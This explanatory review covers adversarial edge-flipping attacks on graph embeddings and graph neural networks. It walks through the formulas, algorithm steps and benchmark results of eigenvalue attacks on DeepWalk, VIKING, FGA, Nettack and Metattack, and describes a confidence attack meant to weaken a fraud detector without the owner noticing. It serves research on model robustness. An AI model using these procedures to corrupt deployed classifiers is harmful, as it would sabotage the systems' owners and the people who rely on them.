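Apart from a constant factor and the logarithm, DeepWalk's matrix is S = Σ h(λ) uuᵀ, summed over all N eigenvectors u. An attacker who knows how flipping an edge changes each eigenvalue λ can therefore estimate how it changes the matrix.

For a flip of the link between nodes i and j, the change is approximately

Δλ = Δw · ( 2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²) ),

where Δw is +1 if the attacker adds the link and −1 if the attacker removes it. The formula assumes that each u has been scaled so that the sum of dₖuₖ² over all nodes is 1. The term 2uᵢuⱼ comes from the two entries of A that change, and the term with λ comes from the two degrees. Sun and colleagues had treated the degrees as constant in their derivative, so this formula includes an effect that theirs misses.

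The formula is short because it uses the eigenproblem Au = λDu. Qiu and colleagues had analysed DeepWalk through a normalised matrix, in which each link is divided by the square roots of the degrees at its ends. Flipping the link between nodes i and j rescales every link of both nodes in that matrix, but in Au = λDu it only adds to or subtracts from two entries of A and two of D.

The formula still relies on a derivative, since it multiplies the rate at which λ changes with the link's weight by a full step of ±1. But the method then puts the new λ into the powers, squares and sums and evaluates them in full, whereas an ordinary gradient attack uses a linear approximation for the entire chain from link to loss.

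Two gaps separate the new eigenvalues from the loss. The singular values of S′, the matrix after the flip, are not simply |h(λ′)|, but they have an upper bound. After sorting, the p-th of them is at most

σ̃ₚ = |h(λ′)| / d′ₘᵢₙ,

where d′ₘᵢₙ is the smallest degree after the flip. The other gap is the logarithm. Bojchevski and Günnemann knew of no way to get from the eigenvalues of a matrix to those of its entry-by-entry logarithm, so they left it out. The final score for a flip is

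L₃ = ( (vol + 2Δw) / (Tb) ) · √( Σ σ̃ₚ² ), again with p from K + 1 to N.

The attacker maximises L₃, which is an upper bound on a loss without the logarithm. A high bound doesn't guarantee a high loss, so the argument for using the score depends on how closely it tracks the real loss in tests.

### A path of three nodes

Adding the link 1–3 to the path 1–2–3 turns it into a triangle. Before the flip, the degrees are 1, 2 and 1, and the eigenvalues are 1, 0 and −1.

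| λ before | u | Predicted change | Predicted λ | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| −1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 | −1/2 |

The prediction is poor. The predicted eigenvalues are the same three numbers as before the new link, with two of them swapped, but both of those actually become −1/2.

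The flip is too large a change for this graph. It doubles the degrees of nodes 1 and 3, but the formula keeps the old eigenvectors at their old scale. Restoring the scale to 1 with the new degrees alone helps, since the three estimates become 1, −1/2 and −1/3.

One flip disturbs a large graph much less. The dₖuₖ² must sum to 1 over the whole graph, and the degrees in the version of Cora used here add up to 15,962, compared with 4 in the path. If u is spread evenly, each uₖ² is about 1/15,962 and a flip moves λ by at most about 0.00025. The formula can still be as wrong as it was for the path when two papers each have only one link, to the same third paper. Such a pair has an eigenvector with entries 0.71 and −0.71, as in the path, and zeros everywhere else. Linking the two papers moves its eigenvalue from 0 to −1/2, but the formula again predicts −1. Randomly chosen pairs should rarely be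 of this kind.

Bojchevski and Günnemann checked the formula on 5,000 random flips in Cora by recomputing the eigenvalues in full. The errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. But the changes caused by the flips are also tiny compared with the eigenvalues, and the attacker needs accurate estimates of those changes, so the errors may still be too large.

In their other, more convincing test, they computed the true loss L₁, including the logarithm, for 20,000 random candidate flips in Cora and correlated it with each estimate. With K = 32, the correlation was 0.11 for the gradient version and 0.90 for the closed form, and they found the same pattern for K = 64 and K = 128. The closed form therefore ranks flips well even though it uses a bound and omits the logarithm, while the gradient version does only slightly better than chance.

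They did not separate the causes of the difference. The size of the step is one likely cause. Another may be NetMF's treatment of small entries, which they adopted. It makes the gradient zero for every entry below 1, even if a whole flip would lift that entry above 1. The figure of 0.11 applies to this gradient, and Sun and colleagues did find harmful links with theirs. A correlation over all candidates also doesn't directly measure whether the few hundred top-ranked flips are the right ones.

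### Choosing the links

The attack computes the eigenvectors once, draws C candidate flips at random, scores each with L₃ and flips the f candidates with the highest scores. For additions, C was 20,000, which is roughly one in 200 of the about 3.9 million missing links in Cora. The attack scores each flip on the clean graph, as though it were the only one, so it cannot account for flips that reinforce or duplicate each other.

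The running time is of order N·|E| + C·N log N, where |E| is the number of links and C is the number of candidates. The first term is for computing the eigenvectors and the second for sorting N values per candidate. The method isn't obviously more efficient than the gradient version, which has the drawback that it scales as N². A connected graph has at least N − 1 links, so N·|E| is also at least about N², and N eigenvectors with N entries each also fill an N × N table. The method's main advantage is accuracy, though it can also score candidates in parallel.

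For additions, Bojchevski and Günnemann got better results from a method they call add-by-remove. The attacker adds several times too many random links, then uses the score to choose which to remove until f are left. With f = 100 and a factor of five, for example, the attacker adds 500 links and removes 400. They don't explain the improvement, but one possible reason is that the links are scored on a graph that already contains the other additions. The method is now available for general use in DeepRobust, a software library for attacks and defences. Its documentation page *Node Embedding Attack and Defense* has examples of adding, removing and add-by-remove, with 10,000 candidates for the two kinds of addition.

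The eigenvalue formula also has other uses. *Community-Invariant Graph Contrastive Learning* (2024) applies it to choose which links to drop or add when making altered copies of a graph for training. *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), a defence paper, uses it to argue that flipping a link changes eigenvalues near zero the least, on average.

### The damage to the whole embedding

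Bojchevski and Günnemann measured general damage by retraining the standard DeepWalk on each altered graph, with a window of 5 and a 64-number vector for each node, and using the vectors to classify nodes. They compared their attack with random flips and with rules that pick links by degree or by eigenvector centrality, which is high for links that touch other links with high centrality.

The most striking result was on PolBlogs, where adding 6% more links, about 1,000, lowered classification performance by more than 23%. Removing links from the same graph did less damage. On Cora, the attack did up to about 5% more damage than the strongest competing method. The degree rule came closest to the attack in raising the loss, but another competing method did more harm to classification. The loss is therefore an imperfect guide to how much an attack will harm a specific task.

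In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of random damage by deleting half of all links at random in four graphs. DeepWalk lost 9.63 percentage points of accuracy on average and node2vec lost 9.84, while GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, lost 1.51. The embeddings probably suffer more because they use only the links, whereas a GNN can still use the node features. Guo and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, but their result suggests that these older embedding methods are still more fragile than GNNs when links are wrong.

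Real attackers control only some of the nodes. To imitate this, Bojchevski and Günnemann put a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes off limits and discarded every candidate flip that touched one of them. At 50%, only about a quarter of all node pairs remain. The damage shrank as more nodes were put off limits, but even at 50% it stayed above that of the rival rules.

They also examined whether a simple rule could find the same links. The 1,000 top-ranked links on Cora involved nodes of low, medium and high degree, and their centrality was distributed much like that of the remaining links. They concluded that degree and centrality cannot identify the harmful links and that an attacker needs a principled method.

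The conclusion holds for recognising the links this attack selects, but it doesn't mean that simple rules do little harm. Mara and colleagues, including Günnemann, later found that degree-based attacks were among the most damaging of 14 simple strategies. Their main comparison used a budget of 20% of the links and left out optimisation-based attacks, so it doesn't show how close a degree rule would come to the eigenvalue method at a small budget.

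### Aiming at one node

To misclassify one particular node, the attacker has to know how a flip changes that node's vector, and for that the eigenvalues alone are not enough. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimated the change in each eigenvector as

Δu ≈ −(A − λD)⁺ (ΔA − Δλ·D − λ·ΔD) u.

A − λD has no ordinary inverse because it sends u to zero, so the formula uses the pseudo-inverse, marked ⁺, which inverts the matrix where possible. The pseudo-inverse doesn't depend on the flip, so the attacker computes it once per eigenvector and reuses it for every candidate flip. Computing the changes in the eigenvectors took a few minutes.

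From the eigenvectors they built stand-in embeddings, multiplying each u by its h(λ). These performed about as well as the usual ones on later tasks. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the clean stand-in embeddings.
2. For every possible flip of one of the target's own links, estimate the target's new vector.
3. Compute the classification margin the target would then have, averaged over ten classifiers.
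4. Make the f flips with the lowest margins.

The stand-ins are used only to choose the flips, and the evaluation used real DeepWalk embeddings. The procedure keeps the classifier fixed, although its owner would retrain it as well. Accounting for that retraining would add a third level to the problem, which the paper leaves for later work. The paper restricts the flips to the target's own links because flipping links elsewhere did much less damage in early trials.

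Bojchevski and Günnemann tried this on every node in Cora and caused 77.89% of them to be misclassified on average, against 33.64% for random flips. Of the methods compared, only theirs ever succeeded on high-degree nodes. However, the budget was a generous d + 3 flips for a node with d links, enough to cut every link and add three new ones. They justified the limit by saying that degrees would not change noticeably, but for a paper with two links, five flips can replace the entire neighbourhood. The large budget also helps explain why random flips succeeded on a third of the nodes.

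For link prediction, the targets were 10% of Cora's links and three times as many unlinked pairs, and the attacker could not flip any of them. The attack picked the flips elsewhere that would most reduce average precision on the targets. Flipping about 12.5% of the links cut performance by almost 10%. Removals did more harm than additions, whereas Sun and colleagues had found that additions did more harm. The sampling may explain part of the difference, since Sun and colleagues' attacker could choose among all missing links.

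### What labels add

The general attack needs no class labels. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) also presented an attack that uses neither labels nor the model's predictions. It targets the graph filter, the function that a model in effect applies to the graph's eigenvalues. In *VIKING*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2021) instead gave the attacker labels to see whether these would lead to more harmful flips.

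Their score involves neither eigenvalues nor an embedding. For each node, let s be the share of its neighbours that belong to its own class, and let

θ(A) = √( Σ s² ), summed over all nodes.

The score of a flip is θ(A) − θ(A′), so flips that reduce homophily score higher. The paper's algorithm listing omits the subtraction. This omission would reverse the ranking and is presumably a mistake. Joining two nodes of different classes lowers s from 1 to 0.5 for a node with one same-class neighbour, but only from 1 to 0.9 for a node with nine. Before scoring removals, the attack marks one random link per node as safe, so that no node becomes isolated.

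Gupta and Chakraborty compared this with the attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann. These are the classification scores (micro F1, where 1 is perfect) on Cora after 1,000 flips, about one flip for every eight links.

| Embedding | Flips | Clean | Random | No labels (Bojchevski and Günnemann) | With labels (VIKING) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Added | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepWalk | Removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
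| DeepWalk | Both | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| node2vec | Added | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| node2vec | Removed | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| node2vec | Both | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| LINE | Added | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| LINE | Removed | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| LINE | Both | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Labels help when the attacker adds links, but for removals the attack without labels does more damage to all three embeddings. This may be because the score is zero for many of the links in a graph with strong homophily. If two linked papers and all their neighbours belong to the same class, deleting the link leaves each paper's share of same-class neighbours at 1, so the score is zero.

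The clean scores for LINE should be the same in all three rows, but they range from 0.73 to 0.76, so gaps of two or three hundredths are weak evidence. DeepWalk's gap of 0.11 for additions is much larger, but it is partly due to a weak baseline, since the eigenvalue attack did less harm than random additions on all three embeddings. Gupta and Chakraborty may have run that attack with direct additions, which Bojchevski and Günnemann had already found inferior to add-by-remove. On PolBlogs, 1,000 additions chosen with labels lowered DeepWalk's score from 0.95 to 0.81, a relative drop of about 15%. Bojchevski and Günnemann had reported a larger drop of 23% without labels for about the same number of links, although the experimental settings differ.

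For link prediction on Cora, Gupta and Chakraborty reported only edge removals. Using labels to choose the edges made almost no difference compared with choosing them at random. DeepWalk's average precision fell from 0.95 to 0.91 with labels and to 0.92 with random removals.

An attacker doesn't need every label to use this method. In a second version, Gupta and Chakraborty started with 10% of the labels, trained a classifier on DeepWalk vectors and used it to predict the rest. They reported results comparable to those with full labels. This works because classes can be predicted well from the embedding under attack.

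Mara and colleagues were more sceptical of labels. In their tests on Citeseer, attacks with full knowledge of the labels were not significantly stronger than attacks based on degree alone. They also showed that the approach depends on homophily. In a university database where links join only nodes of different types, such as students and courses, adding links between differently labelled nodes made node2vec's vectors easier to classify correctly. On such a graph every s is already zero, so an attack using Gupta and Chakraborty's score cannot reduce s any further.

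## How does the Fast Gradient Attack work?

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) of Chen and colleagues takes its gradients from a trained GCN, so it avoids the difficulty of differentiating DeepWalk or LINE.

### The gradient of a GCN

The attacker trains a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and then fixes its weights. For a target node t, the loss is the cross-entropy of its prediction, which is

L = −log(predicted probability of the true class).

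The attacker wants to make the loss large. The loss is about 0.1 when the GCN gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

The GCN's formula multiplies by the adjusted adjacency matrix Â twice. In the outer multiplication, each neighbour j adds its own list of class scores hⱼ, which is row j of ReLU(ÂXW₀)W₁, to the target's scores with weight Âₜⱼ. The derivative with respect to this weight is

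∂L/∂Âₜⱼ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) hⱼₖ,

where k runs over the classes, pₖ is the target's predicted probability for class k, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes and the GCN gives the target's true class a probability of 0.7. The differences pₖ − yₖ are then −0.3 and 0.3. A node with scores (0, 2) has a derivative of 0.6, so linking the target to it raises the loss. A node with scores (2, 0) has a derivative of −0.6, so linking to it would make the prediction safer.

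The gradient with respect to A is the gradient with respect to Â divided by √(dₜdⱼ), plus a correction for the change in degrees. Each d again counts the node itself. If dₜ is 4, a node with d = 2 and scores (0, 2) contributes 0.6/√8, or about 0.21, while a node with the same scores and d = 26 contributes about 0.06. All else being equal, the gradient is therefore larger for new neighbours with few links.

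The inner multiplication adds similar terms for the links of the target's neighbours, because those links change what the neighbours pass on. A pair of nodes can have a nonzero derivative only if at least one of them is the target or lies within two links of it. FGA can therefore find useful flips that don't touch the target, whereas the simplified gradient for LINE was zero for such flips. The attacker can use the software that trains the GCN to compute these derivatives in one backward pass, just as it computes the derivatives for the weights.

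### The algorithm

The attack has six steps:

1. Train the GCN on the clean graph.
2. Compute gᵢⱼ = ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ for every pair of nodes.
3. Replace gᵢⱼ and gⱼᵢ with their average, and set the diagonal to zero.
4. Discard the pairs whose gradient calls for an impossible change. These are linked pairs with a positive gradient and unlinked pairs with a negative one.
5. Flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient.
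6. Go back to step 2 with the changed graph, until the attack has made K flips.

Step 3 is necessary because the two entries for a pair have different roles in the formula. Aₜⱼ controls what the target receives from node j, and Aⱼₜ controls what node j receives from the target. A flip changes both entries, so its estimated effect is the sum of the two derivatives. Averaging them instead halves every score, so the ranking stays the same.

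Steps 4 and 5 amount to a first-order estimate of the damage. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, write it as

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ · ΔAᵢⱼ,

where ΔAᵢⱼ is +1 for an addition and −1 for a removal. The discarded pairs are those for which the estimate is negative. Chen and colleagues describe step 4 as a comparison with the original graph, but a program has to check the current graph, or it could add the same link twice.

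The weights stay fixed while the attack runs, because step 6 returns to step 2 rather than step 1. FGA therefore computes its gradient as an evasion attack does, and *HeTa* (2025), a paper about attacks on graphs with several types of link, lists it as one. But Chen and colleagues tested FGA as a poisoning attack, retraining the GCN on the altered graph before they measured the damage.

FGA has direct, indirect and unlimited variants, which differ only in the pairs that step 5 can choose. The direct variant suits a person who can choose their friends but knows little about the rest of the network. A network's manager might prefer the indirect variant because its changes are harder to notice. The unlimited variant can flip any pair.

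The word "fast" refers to the time each flip takes. One backward pass scores every pair of nodes, while Nettack first selects candidate links that fit the graph's degree distribution and then scores them. On Cora, the running time of both attacks grew in proportion to the number of flips, but Nettack took much longer. Like the gradient attacks on embeddings, FGA needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, which for a graph of 100,000 nodes would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

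### Why additions tend to win

A model with one layer and no trained weights is enough to show which links the gradient prefers. Suppose each node has a vote, and the target's score s is the average of its own vote and its neighbours' votes. A positive score means the right class. If n nodes vote, the derivative of the score with respect to the weight of a link to node j is

∂s/∂aⱼ = (vⱼ − s) / n,

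where vⱼ is the vote of node j. The derivative depends on how far the vote is from the current average.

Suppose the target and its two neighbours each vote +1, so the score, which is the average vote, is 1. For a link to an outsider that votes −2, the gradient is (−2 − 1)/3 = −1. Adding the link actually lowers the score by 0.75, to (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. For the link to an existing neighbour, the gradient is (1 − 1)/3 = 0, and in this example removing the link does leave the score at 1.

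The attacker then recomputes the gradients. Removing a neighbour with a vote of +1 would now help slightly, with a predicted change of −0.19, but adding a second outsider with a vote of −2 would help more, with a predicted change of −0.56. The attacker adds the outsider, the score becomes −1/5, and the model misclassifies the target.

As with embeddings, additions give the attacker far more choice, here among nodes with extreme votes. Under homophily, most of the votes that could be removed are close to the average. The gradient also overestimates the effect of additions and underestimates that of removals, because it divides by n in both cases, while the true change is (vⱼ − s)/(n + 1) for an addition and −(vⱼ − s)/(n − 1) for a removal. If the target votes +1 and its neighbours vote +1 and +4, the score is 2. Removing the +4 or adding a −2 would lower it to 1, but the gradient predicts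 a change of −0.67 for the removal and −1.33 for the addition.

Tests on trained GCNs also show that additions are stronger. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) tried every possible flip of a single link at each node. One flip was enough to change the prediction for most nodes, and additions succeeded on more nodes than deletions did. The search didn't use a gradient, so the bias in the estimate can't explain this result. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, examined graphs after an attack and found that most of the added links joined nodes with different labels and very dissimilar features. The strongest attacks in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) also consisted mostly of additions, for every model tested.

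*MGA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, reports that FGA rarely deletes links. The attack brings the target closer to nodes of other classes but hardly moves it away from those of its own class. The paper also found that attacks tended to do better when the chosen links joined low-degree nodes, as the division by √(dₜdⱼ) would suggest.

### Results on the GCN

Chen and colleagues picked 20 random targets from each class and allowed at most 20 flips per target. They also attacked 40 hubs, the nodes with the most links, and 40 bridges, the nodes that lie on the largest share of shortest paths. Each cell below gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN misclassified, followed by the average number of flips needed. A failed attack counts as 20 flips.

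| Graph | Targets | FGA, unlimited | FGA, direct | FGA, indirect | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Random | 100% / 2.54 | 100% / 3.21 | 88.28% / 6.77 | 92.87% / 6.09 |
| Cora | Hubs | 88.90% / 6.48 | 87.18% / 6.62 | 54.54% / 14.37 | 85.71% / 8.64 |
| Cora | Bridges | 92.59% / 4.63 | 88.89% / 4.78 | 55.56% / 10.93 | 86.21% / 7.07 |
| Citeseer | Random | 100% / 3.52 | 100% / 3.88 | 91.36% / 7.69 | 87.50% / 6.88 |
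| Citeseer | Hubs | 100% / 5.11 | 100% / 5.23 | 65.71% / 9.77 | 97.22% / 7.89 |
| Citeseer | Bridges | 96.97% / 4.94 | 96.97% / 5.03 | 66.67% / 11.61 | 82.59% / 7.63 |
| PolBlogs | Random | 87.87% / 8.42 | 85.74% / 8.82 | 25.53% / 17.61 | 82.97% / 11.89 |
| PolBlogs | Hubs | 50.00% / 14.78 | 45.00% / 15.28 | 5.00% / 19.70 | 10.00% / 18.95 |
| PolBlogs | Bridges | 62.16% / 14.65 | 54.05% / 14.95 | 5.26% / 19.29 | 45.95% / 13.08 |

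On Cora, unlimited FGA made the GCN misclassify every randomly chosen target, with an average of 2.54 flips, while Nettack succeeded on 92.87% of targets with an average of 6.09. This comparison favors FGA because Nettack could only change links at the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that direct FGA is the fairer comparison, and it still did better than Nettack, averaging 3.21 flips on Cora. Nettack's failed attacks raise its average, but its successful ones still took about five flips.

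Unlike FGA, Nettack also had to choose links that preserve the degree distribution, which may explain some of its extra flips. FGA's lead in success rate on PolBlogs, 85.74% to 82.97%, amounts to roughly one blog, because that graph has only two classes and hence about 40 random targets. On the bridges in PolBlogs, Nettack needed fewer flips on average than any version of FGA, though it failed more often.

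Chen and colleagues stress that a few flips are a tiny change to a graph of more than 5,000 links, but the limit of 20 flips is five times the number of links the average Cora paper has.

The gradient helps FGA choose among nodes of the wrong class as well as find them. A simpler rule called DICE removes some of the target's links at random and adds links to random nodes of other classes. With 20 flips on a Cora paper with four links, it would remove two and add 18. DICE succeeded on only 54.95% of the random targets, probably because the added links are spread over six other classes and none of them gains enough to become the predicted class. FGA can keep choosing nodes that push the prediction toward the same wrong class.

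Hubs are harder to attack because the attacker has to offset more nodes in the average. If n nodes each contribute +1, the attacker must add more than n/2 outsiders that each contribute −2 to make the score negative. That is two additions when n is 3, but more than 20 when n exceeds 40. Indirect attacks on hubs in PolBlogs nearly always failed, but indirect attacks on ordinary nodes in the sparse graphs Cora and Citeseer had success rates of around 90%.

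### Successors

The same group soon adapted FGA to link prediction in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2018). Their iterative gradient attack takes its gradients from a graph auto-encoder, which uses a two-layer GCN to compute a vector for each node and predicts a link between two nodes when the product of their vectors is high enough. The attack follows the same steps as FGA, except that it uses the error on a single target link instead of the target node's loss and can flip several node pairs per round.

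They also ran a version that computes the gradient only once, which measures how much the repetition in FGA contributes. Against the auto-encoder, the single gradient succeeded on 25% of target links in a co-author network, 37% in a network of yeast proteins and 15% in a Facebook network. Recomputing it after each flip raised these rates to 56%, 70% and 53%. The budgets were large, since the attacker could make as many flips as there were links at the two ends of the target, or about 190 on average for Facebook. The auto-encoder was still the hardest model to fool, even though the attack used the auto-encoder's gradients, while simple rules such as counting common neighbours failed almost every time.

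The momentum version, MGA, aims to keep the attack from committing to a link that looks best only for the moment. It ranks pairs by a running total,

mₖ = 0.5 · mₖ₋₁ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁,

where gₖ is the gradient in round k and ‖gₖ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. A pair with a high gradient over several rounds thus beats one with a brief peak. For random targets, Chen and colleagues report an average of 1.74 flips on Cora against 2.54 for FGA, and a success rate of 100% on PolBlogs against 87.87%. The FGA figures match those of 2018 to the last digit, so they were probably copied, and the two attacks may not have faced the same targets. For indirect attacks on Cora, momentum made the results worse, with 8.91 flips against 6.77.

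*Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies a gradient attack to networks that change over time. The victim model predicts the next snapshot of the network from a series of past ones, and the attacker alters the past snapshots to hide a future link. According to the paper, the node pair with the largest gradient isn't always the best one to flip, and even the sign of the gradient can mislead. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist pairs in each snapshot. It then tries the shortlisted flips and keeps the one that most reduces the predicted probability of the target link.

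In a network of leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee, FGA hid 54% of the 100 links that the model considered most likely, using up to ten changes per link. The version that checks a few candidate flips in each round and keeps the best one hid 93% in a comparable running time. A much larger search over sequences of flips hid only 94%.

Later work by other groups includes *IGA-LWP* (January 2026), which uses the same cycle of symmetrising, ranking and repeating. Because a link's weight can change by a small amount, the attacker no longer has to turn a derivative into adding or removing a whole link.

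### An attack on confidence

FGA is also still used as a baseline. *HeTa* uses the FGA implementation from the DeepRobust library, and Ngo and colleagues include FGA in their 2026 benchmark. Dang and colleagues build on FGA for a different kind of attack, which changes a GNN's confidence but not its predicted class. For example, a fraud detector might still label an account fraudulent, but with 60% confidence instead of 99%, which is too low for the system to act without human review. Since accuracy doesn't fall, the owner may not notice that anything is wrong.

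The simplest version runs FGA with a new loss. To raise confidence, the attacker minimises 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the highest class probability. To lower it, the attacker minimises p₁ − p₂, the gap between the two highest. The attacker knows the model and can only change links at the target.

Raising confidence this way works, but lowering it often fails. With seven classes, confidence could fall to 1/7, but the gap between the top two classes is already zero when each has a probability of 0.5. A single flip can also make the second class the most likely, which breaks the rule that the label must not change. Many attacks ended without a single permitted flip, mostly on nodes with a confidence of around 0.55.

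Dang and colleagues made four changes. Their loss measures the distance from a uniform distribution over all classes. They multiply each flip's score by an estimate of the gap p₁ − p₂ that would remain after the flip, to avoid flips likely to change the label. If the label does change, the loss switches to one that restores it. The attack also keeps several altered graphs at once instead of following only the best.

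On 100 targets, the full method succeeded every time, lowered confidence by 0.364 on average and took 9.5 seconds. FGA succeeded on 76, lowered confidence by 0.285 and took 4.9 seconds. Random flips at the target succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, so the gradient helped plain FGA little here. The iterative gradient attack never succeeded and took 15,921 seconds. Its steps are so similar to FGA's that it probably failed because of a problem with the implementation.

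Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the usual measure of the damage. On Cora, with temperature scaling (a common correction), the error was 0.045 before any attack, 0.048 after the FGA version and 0.089 after the full method.

Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. This holds for attacks that lower confidence. If every prediction fell to a confidence of 1/C, where C is the number of classes, the calibration error would be the accuracy minus 1/C. For attacks that raise confidence, they derive an error of ((C − 2) · accuracy + 1)/C. This can't be right, because a model that is always correct and always certain is perfectly calibrated, but with seven classes the formula gives it an error of 0.86. The proof appears to count correct predictions of the other classes as errors. Raising an accurate model's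 confidence can add only a little error, and the measured effect was modest. On Cora, again with temperature scaling, the error rose from 0.045 to 0.070.

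## How were gradient attacks developed further for graph neural networks?

Gradient attacks on GNNs share three steps with those on DeepWalk and LINE. The attacker lets the entries of A take any real value, computes the derivative of a loss with respect to each entry, and then converts the entries back to zeros and ones without exceeding the budget. The derivative is much easier to compute for a GNN. A trained GNN has fixed weights and a loss based on labels, so an evasion attack needs only ordinary backpropagation, whereas Sun and colleagues had to differentiate the solution of an optimisation problem to attack DeepWalk.

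FGA works this way, and it has four weaknesses. Its gradient only approximates the effect of a whole flip, it does not account for the victim model being retrained, it never undoes a flip, and it needs a gradient entry for every pair of nodes. Other attacks, two of them slightly older than FGA, address these weaknesses in different ways.

### The first gradient baseline

Dai and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning and included a gradient attack, GradArgmax, for comparison. A GNN normally sums over a node's neighbours, so its formula has no term to differentiate for a missing link. Dai and colleagues therefore multiplied the message between every pair of nodes by a coefficient that is 1 if the pair is linked and 0 otherwise. This leaves the output unchanged but gives every pair a derivative. The attack then adds or removes links between the pairs with the largest derivatives,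 much as FGA does.

In their test on node classification, the attacker could delete just one link within two steps of the target. This left few enough options to try them all and compare the gradient's choice with the best one. On Cora, the deletion chosen by the gradient lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.3%, while the best deletion lowered it to 70.7% and a random one to 78.5%. The gradient's choice thus caused about 94% of the largest possible drop in accuracy on Cora, and similar shares on Citeseer and on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. On a payment network with 2.4 million nodes, it caused about two thirds. The test did not cover additions, where the attacker has far more pairs to choose from.

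GradArgmax did much worse when the model had to classify whole graphs. The task was to tell whether a random graph consisted of one, two or three separate pieces. For graphs of 15 to 20 nodes and a GNN with four rounds of message passing, GradArgmax lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 95.8%, no better than random changes, while a genetic algorithm lowered it to 65.3%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the final pooling step, which combines all node vectors into one. During backpropagation, this step spreads the gradient over all nodes, so most node pairs end up with similar gradient values.

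### Nettack: exact scores on a simpler model

Zügner and colleagues avoided gradients for links altogether. They simplified the GCN until the exact effect of a flip was cheap to compute. Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into one, and the model becomes

Z′ = softmax( Â² X W ).

The attacker trains this surrogate on the clean graph and then keeps W fixed. XW is now a constant table with one score per node and class, and the scores of a target t are a weighted sum of its rows, with row t of Â² as the weights. The attacker wants to maximise

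L = highest score of any wrong class − score of the true class.

The softmax drops out because it shifts all of a node's log-probabilities by the same amount.

A flip therefore matters only through row t of Â². In the small graph of four papers, the row for paper 4 is (0.10, 0.10, 0.27, 0.38). Adding the link 1–4 changes it to (0.24, 0.17, 0.24, 0.28), so paper 1 counts for more than twice as much as before and paper 4's own words count for less. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row from its old value and a few degrees, without multiplying the matrices again. The structure attack then repeats three steps until it has used up the budget:

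1. List the flips that touch a node under the attacker's control and pass a test of the degree distribution.
2. Compute L exactly for each of them.
3. Make the flip with the highest L.

The degree test fits a power law to the degrees of the original graph, to those of the changed graph, and to both together, then compares how well the separate and joint fits describe the data. The threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of pairs of samples that come from the same distribution.

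For each of five random splits of the data, the targets were 40 nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. Attacks were allowed d + 2 changes for a target with d links. A GCN retrained on the Cora-ML graph after Nettack's changes classified 1% of the targets correctly, down from 90%. A gradient baseline lowered the figure to 3%, but Nettack could also change words in the papers. PolBlogs has no word features, so it gives a cleaner comparison for links. There Nettack reduced the share from 93% to 6%. The gradient baseline reduced it only to 41%, which was worse than linking the targets to random blogs of the other class (36%).

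The budget is large enough to delete all of a target's links and add two new ones, so the near-total success is less surprising than it looks. The attack's success after retraining is more informative, because the attacker chose the flips with W held fixed. A few flips around one node probably change the training data too little to move the weights far.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

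A general attack flips hundreds of links, so their effect on the model's weights is hard to ignore. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) included this effect in the gradient of its attack, usually called Metattack.

Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent with step size α:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∂L_train/∂θₜ.

The training loss depends on A at every step, so the final weights θ_T depend on A as well. The derivative of the attacker's loss then has two parts:

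dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + ∂L/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA.

Changing the graph affects a graph neural network's loss directly, through the input, and indirectly, through the weights learned from that graph. FGA uses only the gradient of the direct effect, with the weights held fixed. Metattack also computes the gradient of the indirect effect by recording all the training steps and backpropagating through them. The sum of the two gradients is called the meta-gradient.

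A model with a single weight w shows the difference. It predicts a · w for a node whose correct value is 1, where a is the weight of a link. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on the error ½(aw − 1)², which gives w = 0.5a. At a = 1, the prediction is 0.5. If w is held at 0.5, the derivative of the error with respect to a is −0.25. But training with a larger a would also give a larger w, and the derivative that includes this effect is −0.5.

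Unlike the method that Sun and colleagues used for embeddings, unrolling the training doesn't require the victim model to reach an optimum or the attacker to invert a matrix. However, the attacker has to store the weights from every training step.

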